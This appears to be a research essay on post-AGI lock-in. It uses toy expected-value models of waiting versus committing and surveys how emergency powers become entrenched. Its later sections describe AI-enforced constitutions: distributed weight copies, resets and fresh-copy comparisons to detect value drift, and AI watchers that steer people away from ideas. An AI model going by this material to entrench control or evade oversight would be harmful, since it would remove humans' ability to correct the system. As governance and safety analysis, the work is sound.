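On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, suppose that acting after a full reflection is worth 0.9, losing control is worth 0.05, and committing today is worth 0.3. The figure for committing today already allows for the chance that the commitment later fails. With T = 100, the results are:

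| Yearly hazard | Chance of keeping control for a century | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.36 |
| 1.2% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.16 |

The coalition should wait if its yearly risk of losing control is below about 1.2%. Above that, it should commit now, even though it believes that a decision made after reflection would be three times as good. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance of losing control, and a yearly risk of 2% adds up to 87%.

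The coalition's third option is to improve its security while leaving moral and political questions open. It could search for weapons, inspect its AI systems and watch for plots. If this cut the hazard from 1% to 0.1%, waiting would be worth 0.82 instead of 0.36.

But such measures might close the questions anyway. Let q be the probability that they do, and suppose at first that this would be no worse than committing today, which is worth 0.3. Adopting the measures is then worth (1 − q) × 0.82 + q × 0.3, which is better than unprotected waiting at a 1% hazard until q reaches about 88%. It is also better than committing now at any q below 100%, because its worst result is no worse than a commitment. On these numbers, the coalition should nearly always adopt the measures. But this conclusion depends on the measures working and on an accidental closure being no worse than a deliberate one. If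 the measures alarmed other people so much that the hazard fell only to 0.5%, the limit on q would drop to about 77%. If an accidental closure were worth only 0.1, perhaps because power had passed to whoever ran the surveillance network, the limit would be about 64% even with the hazard at 0.1%.

### Changing the assumptions

A constant hazard is probably the least realistic assumption, since most of the threats that remain after the coalition's victory should be worst in the first few years. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% and falls by a tenth every year. The coalition then has about a 60% chance of lasting the century, and waiting is worth 0.56, compared with less than 0.06 if the hazard stayed at 5%. With this rate of decline, committing early becomes the better choice only if the first-year hazard is above about 12%. Nearly nine-tenths of the total danger would also fall in the first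 twenty years, so strong security measures could lapse after that.

A shorter reflection helps in much the same way. If AI-assisted thinking could do a century's work in ten years, the break-even hazard would rise from 1.2% to about 11.5% a year. Even if the faster reflection produced a result worth only 0.6, waiting ten years at a 2% annual hazard would be worth about 0.5, well above the 0.3 from committing now. A reflection of a million years, among the longest proposed, would be worth waiting for only if the hazard were below about one in 800,000 per year.

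The model also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas a coalition that waits this year can usually still commit next year. At a 2% hazard, the expected loss from delaying a commitment by one year is 0.02 × (0.3 − 0.05), or 0.005. Spending that year checking whether the threats are real, or improving the plan, would easily justify the loss. This is the best argument against committing on the day of victory. It fails only if the coalition is about to lose its ability to commit, and an actor that expects to decline will believe that it is.

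That belief may be exaggerated. Jervis observes that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are, and that they differ in how much they will give up for a little more safety. Suppose the true hazard is 0.5% but the coalition's analysts put it at 2%. The coalition would commit and get 0.3 when waiting was worth 0.56, a loss of 0.26. If the true hazard were 2% and the analysts put it at 0.5%, the coalition would wait and get 0.16 instead of 0.3, a loss of 0.14. With these values, the coalition loses nearly twice as much by overestimating the hazard as by underestimating it by the same amount.

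Averaging the estimates can mislead too. If half the analysts think the hazard is 0.1% and half think it is 3%, the average is 1.55%, and committing looks better at that hazard. But if the two groups are equally likely to be right, waiting is worth about 0.45, which makes it the better choice. The coalition would very probably survive if the hazard is low, and this raises the value of waiting by more than the high-hazard case lowers it. A few years of experience would also help show which group was right.

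Overconfidence about its own values would push the coalition the same way. If its members were sure their current views were nearly correct, they might value committing now at 0.7, which would lower the break-even hazard from 1.2% to about 0.27%. They would then commit in a fairly safe world where waiting was better. People can also be overconfident about reflection. If a century of debate would produce a result worth only 0.5, the break-even hazard is about 0.6%.

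The value of losing control matters just as much. A successor might protect the reflection, or at least do no worse than the coalition's own hasty commitment. If losing control were worth 0.3 instead of 0.05, no hazard could justify committing early. But a cruel successor might create a future worse than an empty universe. If losing control were worth −1, the break-even hazard would fall to about 0.4%, and waiting unprotected at a 1% hazard would be worth about −0.3.

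Such fears seem to favour committing, but a commitment can also go terribly wrong, for instance by permanently denying rights to digital minds that turn out to suffer. If committing now had a one-in-five chance of a result worth −1, its average value would fall from 0.3 to 0.04, and the break-even hazard would rise again to about 0.6%. Security measures could produce a terrible result too. Suppose losing control is worth −1, committing now is worth 0.3, and the measures cut the hazard to 0.1%, so that protected waiting is worth 0.72. If an accidental closure were worth −0.5, the coalition should adopt the measures rather than commit now only if the chance of such a closure was below about 34%.

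## How do temporary security measures become permanent?

The worked example favoured strong security measures that leave moral and political questions open, as long as they were unlikely to close those questions by accident. Nobody can measure that risk in advance, but economists and political scientists have studied several ways it grows. Most of these can happen without anyone planning permanent rule. Each time people review a power they intend to give up later, they can find a good reason to keep it a little longer.

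### Power that buys more time

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A fourth term of eighty years would bring the total to 150, well past the coalition's century. Leaders who at first secured only their own position might later start locking in particular laws too.

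Longer terms alone don't make a government's power permanent. If its leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in every term, however long, they would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halved each term (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Ord's condition for existential security has the same mathematical form but applies to humanity rather than a government. A coalition that learns to shrink humanity's risks century by century will probably have learned a good deal about making its own removal unlikely.

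*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a society that wants even moderate stability after AGI may have to set up central enforcement of international agreements, or rebuild its government so that inspectors can continuously check important AI systems. The paper treats the effort this takes as largely the same however much stability the society wants, so a great deal more stability might then take little extra effort, though it allows that other factors could make each further step harder.

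A security measure that is expensive to build but inexpensive to run can be worth keeping after it would no longer be worth building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surveillance network costs 100 to build and 1 a year to run, and that it prevents harm worth 12 a year in its first decade and 2 a year afterwards. Building it and running it for ten years costs 110 and brings benefits of 120, so the coalition builds it. After ten years the danger has fallen by five-sixths, and the network would no longer be worth its average cost over the first decade, 11 a year. But the 100 is already spent, and keeping the network costs only 1 a year for a benefit of 2. Reviewers comparing those two figures would recommend renewal, unless they also counted the political harm of leaving such a network in place.

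People with no wish to rule for long might still put in the initial effort needed to stabilise society. AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that anyone who hoped to live out a natural lifespan in safety would want a much more stable society. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a group wouldn't have to decide at the start what to make permanent. It could stabilise society in other ways first and grow more confident of its values over hundreds of years, without any sharp moment of lock-in. The long reflection might look like this gradual process from outside.

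Earlier rulers who wanted permanence failed for reasons that may not apply to the coalition. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, reported in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing, evidently because other people remove most dictators first. A dominant coalition has no foreign conqueror to fear, so the end of its emergency powers would depend mainly on its own members and servants.

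### Binding whoever comes next

The coalition can be secure even if none of its factions is. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989), the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson studied a government that wants low public spending but knows that a bigger spender will replace it. The government may borrow more than it would if it expected to stay in power, because the debt forces its successor to spend less, which brings spending closer to the level it wanted. Powell's declining states protect their share by similar means.

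Rui de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) examines which parties protect their policies from later change when doing so makes those policies less effective. Parties that often win elections can gain from mutual restraint, since they'll be back in office soon. Weak parties that are unusually in power are the most inclined to insulate their policies.

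In a simplified model, a policy is worth 1 a year to a faction that controls it, 0 when its opponents do, and 0.6 if it is frozen so that nobody can adapt it. A faction that expects to hold office in a fraction p of future years can expect an average of at most p a year from leaving the policy open, so it should freeze the policy if p is below 0.6. If ten coalition members took equal turns as chair, each would have p = 0.1 and a strong reason to freeze something, unless the rules stopped a chair from doing so alone. Security measures are a convenient way to do this. A chair who fears that the next one will weaken inspections can sign fifty-year contracts for them or dismantle the alternatives.

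### Refusing a reform that one would like

A ruler who does not plan to bind anyone may still refuse to loosen a security measure because of the further changes that could follow. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin give the example of an absolute monarchy whose elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But the reform would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

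The coalition could face the same choice over its surveillance network, with these invented yearly payoffs for the founders:

| Arrangement | Value to the founders |
|---|---|
| The founders run the network alone | 1.0 |
| An elected assembly supervises it | 1.2 |
| The assembly dismantles it | 0.2 |

The founders would like supervision, because an assembly would catch abuses and reassure the neighbours. But an assembly strong enough to supervise the network may also be strong enough to abolish it. If it did so after a year, the founders would get 1.2 in the first year and 0.2 in each later year, for a total of 3 over ten years, compared with 10 if they kept sole control.

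If abolition is uncertain, with probability q, a patient founder compares 1.0 with 1.2 − q and accepts the reform if q is below 20%. Over a century, the founders should refuse if the chance of abolition is more than about 0.46% a year. They would then give up, for reasons unrelated to greed, a reform that both they and the assembly prefer to the present arrangement.

If the assembly promised never to abolish the network, it would face the same commitment problem as a rising state that promises to be generous. The founders could make supervision safe for themselves by keeping a veto over abolition. But that veto would have to outlast every later majority, and it would entrench the founders much as their veto over the results of the reflection does.

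The reform should become easier to accept over time if the threats fade. Suppose that late in the century abolition would be worth 0.9 to the founders instead of 0.2, because few hidden weapons are left to find. They could then tolerate up to about a 67% chance of abolition. But they would have to notice that the threats had faded, and the people best placed to tell them run the network.

### Guards who might turn on the ruler

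Political scientists call a related problem the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues against the usual inference that a ruler who arms against a serious threat runs a greater risk of a coup, on the grounds that a general who seizes power must then face the same threat.

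In their model, a ruler appoints a general and provides an army, the general decides whether to attempt a coup, and then an outside enemy attacks whoever is in charge. Let b be what a loyal general gets if the regime survives, on a scale where ruling in person is worth 1. Let c be the cost of a coup, P₁ the chance of defeating the ruler's own guards and P₂ the chance of defeating the outside enemy. Loyalty is worth b × P₂ and a coup is worth P₁ × P₂ − c, so the general rebels if

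P₂ × (P₁ − b) > c.

Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total fighting strength. If the army has strength 4, the ruler's guards have strength 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, then P₁ is 0.8. When the enemy has strength 1, P₂ is also 0.8, the left side is 0.24 and the general rebels. If the enemy's strength is 12 instead, P₂ falls to 0.25, the left side falls to 0.075 and the general stays loyal.

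When the ruler knows how large the threat is, some mix of rewards and limits on the army always keeps the general loyal, though this sometimes leaves the army weaker than it should be. The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. For example, a ruler who equips an army of strength 4 to face an enemy of strength 12 has made a mistake if the general knows the enemy's strength is only 1.

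The coalition's temporary security measures would be most at risk of becoming permanent after the dangers have shrunk, while the security service is still strong. Its officers would be the first to learn that any hidden arsenals are empty. They would have some reason to keep quiet, because reporting this could lead to budget cuts and new restrictions. The founders would know this, so they couldn't easily tell an honest warning from a self-serving one. A measure might then stay in place for decades after the threat ended, without anyone intending it.

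Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that guards may also betray a ruler by declining to put down a popular uprising. In Paine's account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old regime.

AI guards that do what the coalition intends would remove most of these difficulties, since they would neither launch a coup nor stand aside during one. They would also report when a threat had passed, closing the information gap that McMahon and Slantchev blame for disloyalty.

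But someone has to give the AI guards their orders. If a small committee does, the coalition's other members depend for protection on people who could turn the guards against them, just as rulers have depended on their generals. Human guards have also limited how long a ruler could prolong an emergency, because the ruler had to keep persuading soldiers that the emergency was real or that obeying was in their interest. AI guards would not need persuading, so they would remove one of the limits that used to end emergency powers, while making those powers safer for the coalition to adopt.

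### What emergencies have left behind

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the United States by the economic historian Robert Higgs, gives the best-known account of how governments behave after a crisis. Higgs described a ratchet in which the federal government expanded during the world wars and the Depression and then shrank again, but not to where it would have been without them. Part of what remained was legal authority and public acceptance of it, which government spending figures don't measure.

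A state of emergency gives the executive extra powers and usually suspends some rights. According to the *Introduction* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) to the book *State of Emergency*, nine in ten constitutions provide for one. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one at the same time in early May 2020.

The most direct evidence on whether countries return to normal comes from *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), which measures how long it took, after 850 emergencies, for institutions and the protection of civil liberties to recover to their earlier quality. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly. In countries with certain political characteristics, recovery was slow and may never have happened, and it took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. The coalition's constitution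 would give its executive more power than any of these countries' constitutions did.

*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, describes their study of whether states of emergency damage democracy. They combined records of emergencies with ratings by more than 3,000 country experts and identified 54 cases of substantial democratic decline or breakdown between 1974 and 2016. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency, 86% went on to collapse. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, covers sixty democracies and reports that decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency.

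That figure is relative. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance in an emergency year would be 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. The comparison also doesn't show that emergency powers caused the decline. A war or an insurgency can weaken a democracy with or without a declaration, and leaders who already want more power are more likely to declare an emergency. Turkey's President Erdogan declared one after a failed coup in 2016, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and changed the constitution to give the presidency more power. Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane as the pretext for martial law in the Dominican Republic soon after becoming president in 1930, and ruled for decades.

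*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies than elsewhere, and that a better rule of law raised the risk. This is more worrying because the coalition's leaders are supposed to be better than Trujillo. Permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk, which doesn't fit well with one possible explanation, that governments under strict constitutions simply have more rules to break.

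Some temporary measures become permanent when a government follows them with an ordinary legal change. India's government used emergency measures in Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019, then effectively revoked the region's autonomy through a constitutional change, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Other measures continue because nobody has specified when or how they end. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions cover the start of an emergency in far more detail than its end. Hungary's law of 30 March 2020, for example, let the prime minister rule by decree indefinitely, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* reports.

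None of these governments was dominant in the way the coalition would be. Most faced opposition parties, courts or foreign creditors, and all had soldiers who could refuse orders. The coalition's emergency powers would therefore probably be harder to end than those in the records. But the records also include many rulers who never wanted to end their emergency powers, which makes such powers look harder to end than they would be for a coalition that did.

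### Laws that expire

The obvious remedy is to give the measure an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson proposed this for every constitution and law in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and chose that as the limit. Madison replied that a lapse might leave the country with no government. The coalition would have the same worry about a lapse in its inspections. Jefferson's reasoning also depends on people dying. If medicine ended ageing, the generation that wrote a law could still be in the majority whenever it came up for renewal.

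MacAskill favours explicitly temporary commitments for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, including the rights of AI systems and the use of space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless legislators reauthorise them. They could also lapse after a set amount of computation, which would suit a world where AI systems do a century's thinking in a few years.

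MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Other countries were more willing to join a project led by the United States because the first terms were temporary. The coalition's neighbours might likewise accept inspectors for five years but resist permanent ones. But because Intelsat ran satellites, no member had to fear losing its security if the interim terms lapsed.

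Legislatures' use of expiry dates, or sunset clauses, provides some evidence on whether temporary measures become permanent. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied temporary laws in Israel, which rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of those in the study did expire, contrary to the common assumption that temporary laws become permanent. However, the study covered temporary laws of all kinds, and a measure is harder to let expire when a government believes it is preventing an attack.

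American surveillance law is closer to the coalition's case. The Protect America Act, which widened the government's power to intercept foreign communications, lapsed in February 2008 when Congress couldn't agree on an extension, and Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* reports that the gap lasted until July. Three provisions of the Patriot Act expired in 2015 after ten days of fighting in the Senate. Within days Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The expiry date had forced a real change, because the act ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but the act also restored the three provisions.

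Legal scholars disagree about how often expiry dates make lawmakers reconsider temporary security measures. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, thinks the recurring votes on Section 702, a surveillance power over foreigners abroad, have made Congress deliberate. The 2001 authorisation to use force against those behind the September 11 attacks has no expiry date, and Lauenroth argues that having one would almost certainly have narrowed the authorisation over time. Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates generally give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In an Israeli example of this problem, a campaigner told Shomrim, for *The political turmoil*, that ministers had repeatedly renewed a firearms rule while nobody collected data on its effects.

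Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that expiry dates can entrench the policies they are supposed to limit. Legislators who would have opposed a permanent law vote for a temporary one, then fail to correct it when it comes up for renewal, partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy. Suppose a permanent surveillance law had a 40% chance of passing, while a temporary version had an 80% chance of passing and then a 90% chance of renewal. The expiry date would raise the chance of long-lasting surveillance from 40% to 72%. It would lower that chance only if the chance of renewal were below 50%.

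Berman's argument seems right where the people who want a renewal also control the evidence for it. The coalition could reduce their influence by having outsiders assess the remaining threats before each vote and by requiring a larger majority for each successive renewal. It would also have to make sure that someone switches off the cameras and drones when the law authorizing them expires, since that won't happen automatically.

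### Short pauses that lead to longer ones

The process that extends ten years of power to twenty could also extend a period of reflection. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines the country leading in AI pausing its most advanced development for one month. A month's pause is far easier to agree on than one lasting decades, and the country might manage it alone without losing its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another, and then several more, making each decision with the latest information and better AI advice. In a second example, a global convention has one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and adopts a temporary one that lasts a year. The deliberation could then take months or thousands of years, depending on how long people found they needed.

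On this approach, the coalition could promise on the day of its victory to wait one year rather than a hundred. The most urgent searches for weapons would also take place during that year, and the coalition would then ask whether it still had good reason to wait. A yearly promise is easier to believe, and others would soon find out if the coalition broke it.

Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, objected that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, might also describe a world sliding gradually into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year at a time. Watts also doubted the parallel with entrenched rulers. A ruler's wish to stay in power remains the same while the means improve, so each term makes a longer one more likely. People who are deliberating may decide to stop, and nothing guarantees that a short pause will lead to a longer one. MacAskill argues in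 the post that a little reflection may show people that they need more. That is plausible for people who start out undecided, but less so for those who expect to lose by waiting.

Another commenter, OscarD, pointed out that some people would resist a short pause because it could become a long one. They would reason like the founders who reject a supervising assembly. Someone who would gladly accept a month's delay may vote against it if they think there is more than a slight chance that it will last a century. OscarD noted that keeping quiet about this possibility would be dishonest, and people would probably work it out anyway.

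The coalition's renewals may amount to reflection or to entrenchment, depending partly on how likely each one is to fail. Suppose the coalition must renew its emergency powers every ten years, with nine votes before the century ends. If each vote has a 20% chance of ending the powers, they have a 13% chance of lasting the century. If the first vote has a 20% chance but that chance halves at each later vote, as people get used to the powers and opponents give up, the powers have about a 65% chance of lasting the century and almost the same chance of lasting forever. The expiry clause is the same in both cases, and an observer at the first vote would see no difference between them.

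To check whether the powers are still temporary, the coalition could ask independent forecasters before every vote how likely the powers are to lapse at that vote and at each later one. A low probability for the coming vote may only mean that the danger is still real. If the forecasters expect the threats to fade but still see almost no chance that the powers will lapse at later votes, the measures have become permanent in practice, and the coalition would do better to find that out early.

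## What is fixed when goals are built into an enforcement system?

If the coalition's protections depend on renewal votes, the wrong people might one day win a vote and end a protection the world still needs. To prevent this, the coalition could give AI systems a fixed set of rules covering its most important protections, and enough power to detect and stop breaches, so that no later chair or faction could let the rules lapse. But the coalition would have to answer some questions to write those rules, including some it hoped the system would keep open during a century of reflection.

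### Why a threatened actor would want one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly useful or mixed ones, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make states cooperate when it matters most, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

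Suppose somebody discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He thinks halving their number through persuasion might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many attackers a newly discovered weapon would require. The remaining option is to catch them before they act. If each of the 8,000 could end civilisation alone, police would need to reduce the chance of missing each one to about one in 800,000 to have a 99% chance of stopping them all.

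Bostrom imagines such policing as a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers look at anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. That is several hundred times cheaper than giving everyone a human-level AI watcher at 2022 prices. A new weapon might give only hours or days of warning, so a state might have to build the network in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that even an idle network could make oppression more likely.

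The coalition could adopt this plan more easily than any present government. Bostrom argues that some dangers would require effective global government as well as surveillance, and notes that one dominant superpower could provide it in an emergency. But he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and he warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal something better. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. The coalition can't settle that disagreement on the day of its victory, but if it thinks the hypothesis has even a modest chance of being true, it will want to be able to act on it.

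An enforcement system could also solve the coalition's commitment problems by acting as the sheriff that Fearon's two gunslingers lacked. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it (two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way). People who are sure of their good intentions may feel obliged to go further and protect their own values. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill observes that leaving one's values unprotected can seem morally reckless to anyone who fears a later fascist takeover.

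### How an AI-enforced constitution would work

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. Train an AI system that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the system force. It might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and refer unclear cases to the constitutional AI.
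3. Store copies of the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working systems still have the goals they started with.

For the last step, he imagines a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote. A stored mind can preserve much more than a text. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. An institution could, however, put new cases to a stored AI that had spent a long time discussing the rules with the people who made them.

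Copying solves the problem of faulty hardware. If each of n copies independently has a probability p of being wrong, and n is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

With p at 1%, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The redundancy a long computation needs grows with the logarithm of its length, so a computation of 10¹⁸ steps needs only about twice as much as one of 10⁹. The errors have to be independent, so the copies should be far apart.

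Even if the hardware works perfectly, an enforcement system's goals can change. The system has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are entangled with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them. Its goals also depend on the concepts used to define them. If its concept of a "person" or a "weapon" shifts, so does the meaning of any rule about persons or weapons.

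In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions against drift. The institution can often reset a working system to a thoroughly tested state. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies can supervise the system that does it. Before an important decision, the institution can start many fresh copies of the original, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and have them debate and vote. Voting removes random changes. To catch other changes, the institution can give a fresh copy a faithful summary of what an experienced system now thinks. It has grounds to suspect drift if the copy is confident that the experienced system has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, or if copies reach different verdicts depending on the order in which they heard the arguments.

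Some arguments might fail these tests every time. The three researchers accept that an institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider such arguments, and build weak AI systems to recognise them and steer everyone else away. It could stop investigating philosophical ideas it didn't need and, with enough power, stop the rest of the world from investigating them. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection could survive for a very long time this way. The researchers hope few institutions would do this, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

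A coalition that used these methods fully would defeat its own purpose, because it wants a century of reflection to change people's minds. Suppose that by year 80 nearly everyone, with the best AI advice, has concluded that some computer programs have rights. An original copy from year 0 that heard a summary might well decide that the later systems had drifted. Summoning Madison's ghost would have the same drawback, since a court that consulted him about slavery would get the eighteenth-century views of a man who owned slaves.

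The test for drift can't distinguish corruption from learning unless the founders specify in advance which changes they would welcome. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an institution that resists all change except through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would fix much less than a list of values would. Someone would still have to define what counts as a fair vote or genuine reflection, and the system would defend those definitions against anyone who thought them mistaken.

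The methods also raise a moral question. Finnveden and his co-authors note that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would be seriously wrong if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design systems that these methods wouldn't harm. But a coalition that runs billions of AI watchers before anyone knows whether the methods harm them is already acting on an answer to one of the questions it promised to leave open.

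### What one narrow rule contains

The coalition could try to avoid these difficulties by enforcing very little. Its system might have a single rule, to stop anyone building a weapon that could end civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* uses a similar ban as an example and suggests that such a system needn't judge every borderline case as its makers would, provided that it stops all flagrant violations and seldom interferes with normal life. That seems right for a factory making nuclear missiles, but many other cases are less clear, and the system would have to decide those too.

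An enforcement system first needs a definition of a weapon. A machine that synthesises DNA can make medicines or a plague. A one-tonne spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has about 100 megatons of kinetic energy, roughly twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. More capable AI could also be a weapon, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution might have to prohibit any AI superior to its own, because its watchers wouldn't understand what such a system was doing. A broad definition would give the enforcement system authority over medicine, space travel and AI research, including research on the AI advisers that the reflection relies on, while a narrow one might allow an attacker to complete all but the last step of building a weapon.

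The rule also has to specify whose deaths count. Suppose a company runs 1.5 billion copies of a program and plans to delete them. If the copies are people, the world's population is 9.5 billion and the deletion would kill almost 16% of it, which meets Bostrom's definition of devastation. If they aren't people, the deletion would kill no one. The system must either intervene or allow the deletion. It could protect the programs until the reflection reaches a conclusion, but nobody could switch them off before then and anyone could create more, so by the end of the century they might greatly outnumber humans and expect to vote.

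Ideas are a harder case because some could be as dangerous to the coalition as a bomb. MacAskill's Forethought essay lists highly persuasive new ideologies among the things that could upset the balance of power after AGI, and notes that rulers could use surveillance to reduce such risks. A movement to dismantle the inspection network might build no weapons itself, but its success could allow others to build them. Strict enforcement of the system's rule could therefore justify stopping the movement early.

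Democracies have faced a version of this problem. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer in exile, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937) that fascists were using free speech and elections to destroy both. He wanted democracies to restrict their enemies' parties, private armies and propaganda, even if this meant temporarily suspending some fundamental rights. West Germany's constitution later allowed the Constitutional Court to ban parties that sought to undermine the democratic order, and the court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

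In 2017 the same court declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. It found that the party's aims were unconstitutional but that the party had no realistic chance of achieving them. In 1956 the judges had not required such a chance for a ban. Most people would probably consider the change an improvement, since it leaves harmless extremists alone. It happened because new judges reinterpreted an old text. An AI system that enforced the 1956 interpretation and checked the 2017 ruling against its original copy might have rejected the ruling as drift.

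How much surveillance the rule permits depends on how many innocent people the coalition is willing to disturb. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, and the system flags nearly all of them. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter. If it wrongly flags one in ten thousand, it will flag 800,000, or a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would probably support jailing people at that second ratio after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities. People who had never seen such an attack would presumably refuse, so the error rate the founders built into the system would reflect how frightened they were at the time.

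Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority of the population strongly condemns. That would include mass murder but exclude most political movements. However, he also counts the views of powerful groups in proportion to their power, and in the coalition's world, the coalition holds nearly all the power.

### The amendment dilemma

If the founders can't get all these answers right in the first year, they will want someone to be able to correct them later. But whoever can correct them could also misuse that power. A faction that changed the definition of a weapon to include its opponents' computers would gain a planetary police force with a legal duty to seize them. If nobody can amend the system, no faction can do this, but the founders' mistakes will last as long as the system does.

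Whether the coalition should allow amendments depends on the size of each danger. Suppose, using the scale of the earlier worked example and again with invented numbers, that the rules have a 30% chance of containing a serious error, that the error would cause a loss of 0.5 if it stayed, and that an amendment procedure would fix it 80% of the time. The procedure would prevent an average loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.12. If capture would cause a loss of 0.85, the coalition should allow amendments as long as they add less than about 14 percentage points to the chance of capture over the century, or roughly 0.15% a year. A frightened coalition could easily believe that the added risk was higher than that, and a confident one might think an error much less likely than 30%. Either belief would lead it to forbid amendments.

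The usual compromise is to make amendments difficult. Suppose ten members vote, and each independently has a 70% chance of recognising a real error and a 5% chance of being under an enemy's control. If six votes are enough, the members have about an 85% chance of correcting the error, and the enemy has about a three in a million chance of controlling six members. If the rules require unanimity, as the founders' veto does, the chance of correcting the error falls to about 3%. In return, the coalition removes a risk that was already tiny. No voting threshold protects against the more serious danger, which is that one cause compromises all ten members at once, such as the corruption of an AI adviser they all use.

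Germany has had a partly unamendable constitution since 1949. Article 79(3) of its Basic Law, often called the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered that the Nazis had used constitutional forms to end the Weimar Republic, above all in the Enabling Act of 1933.

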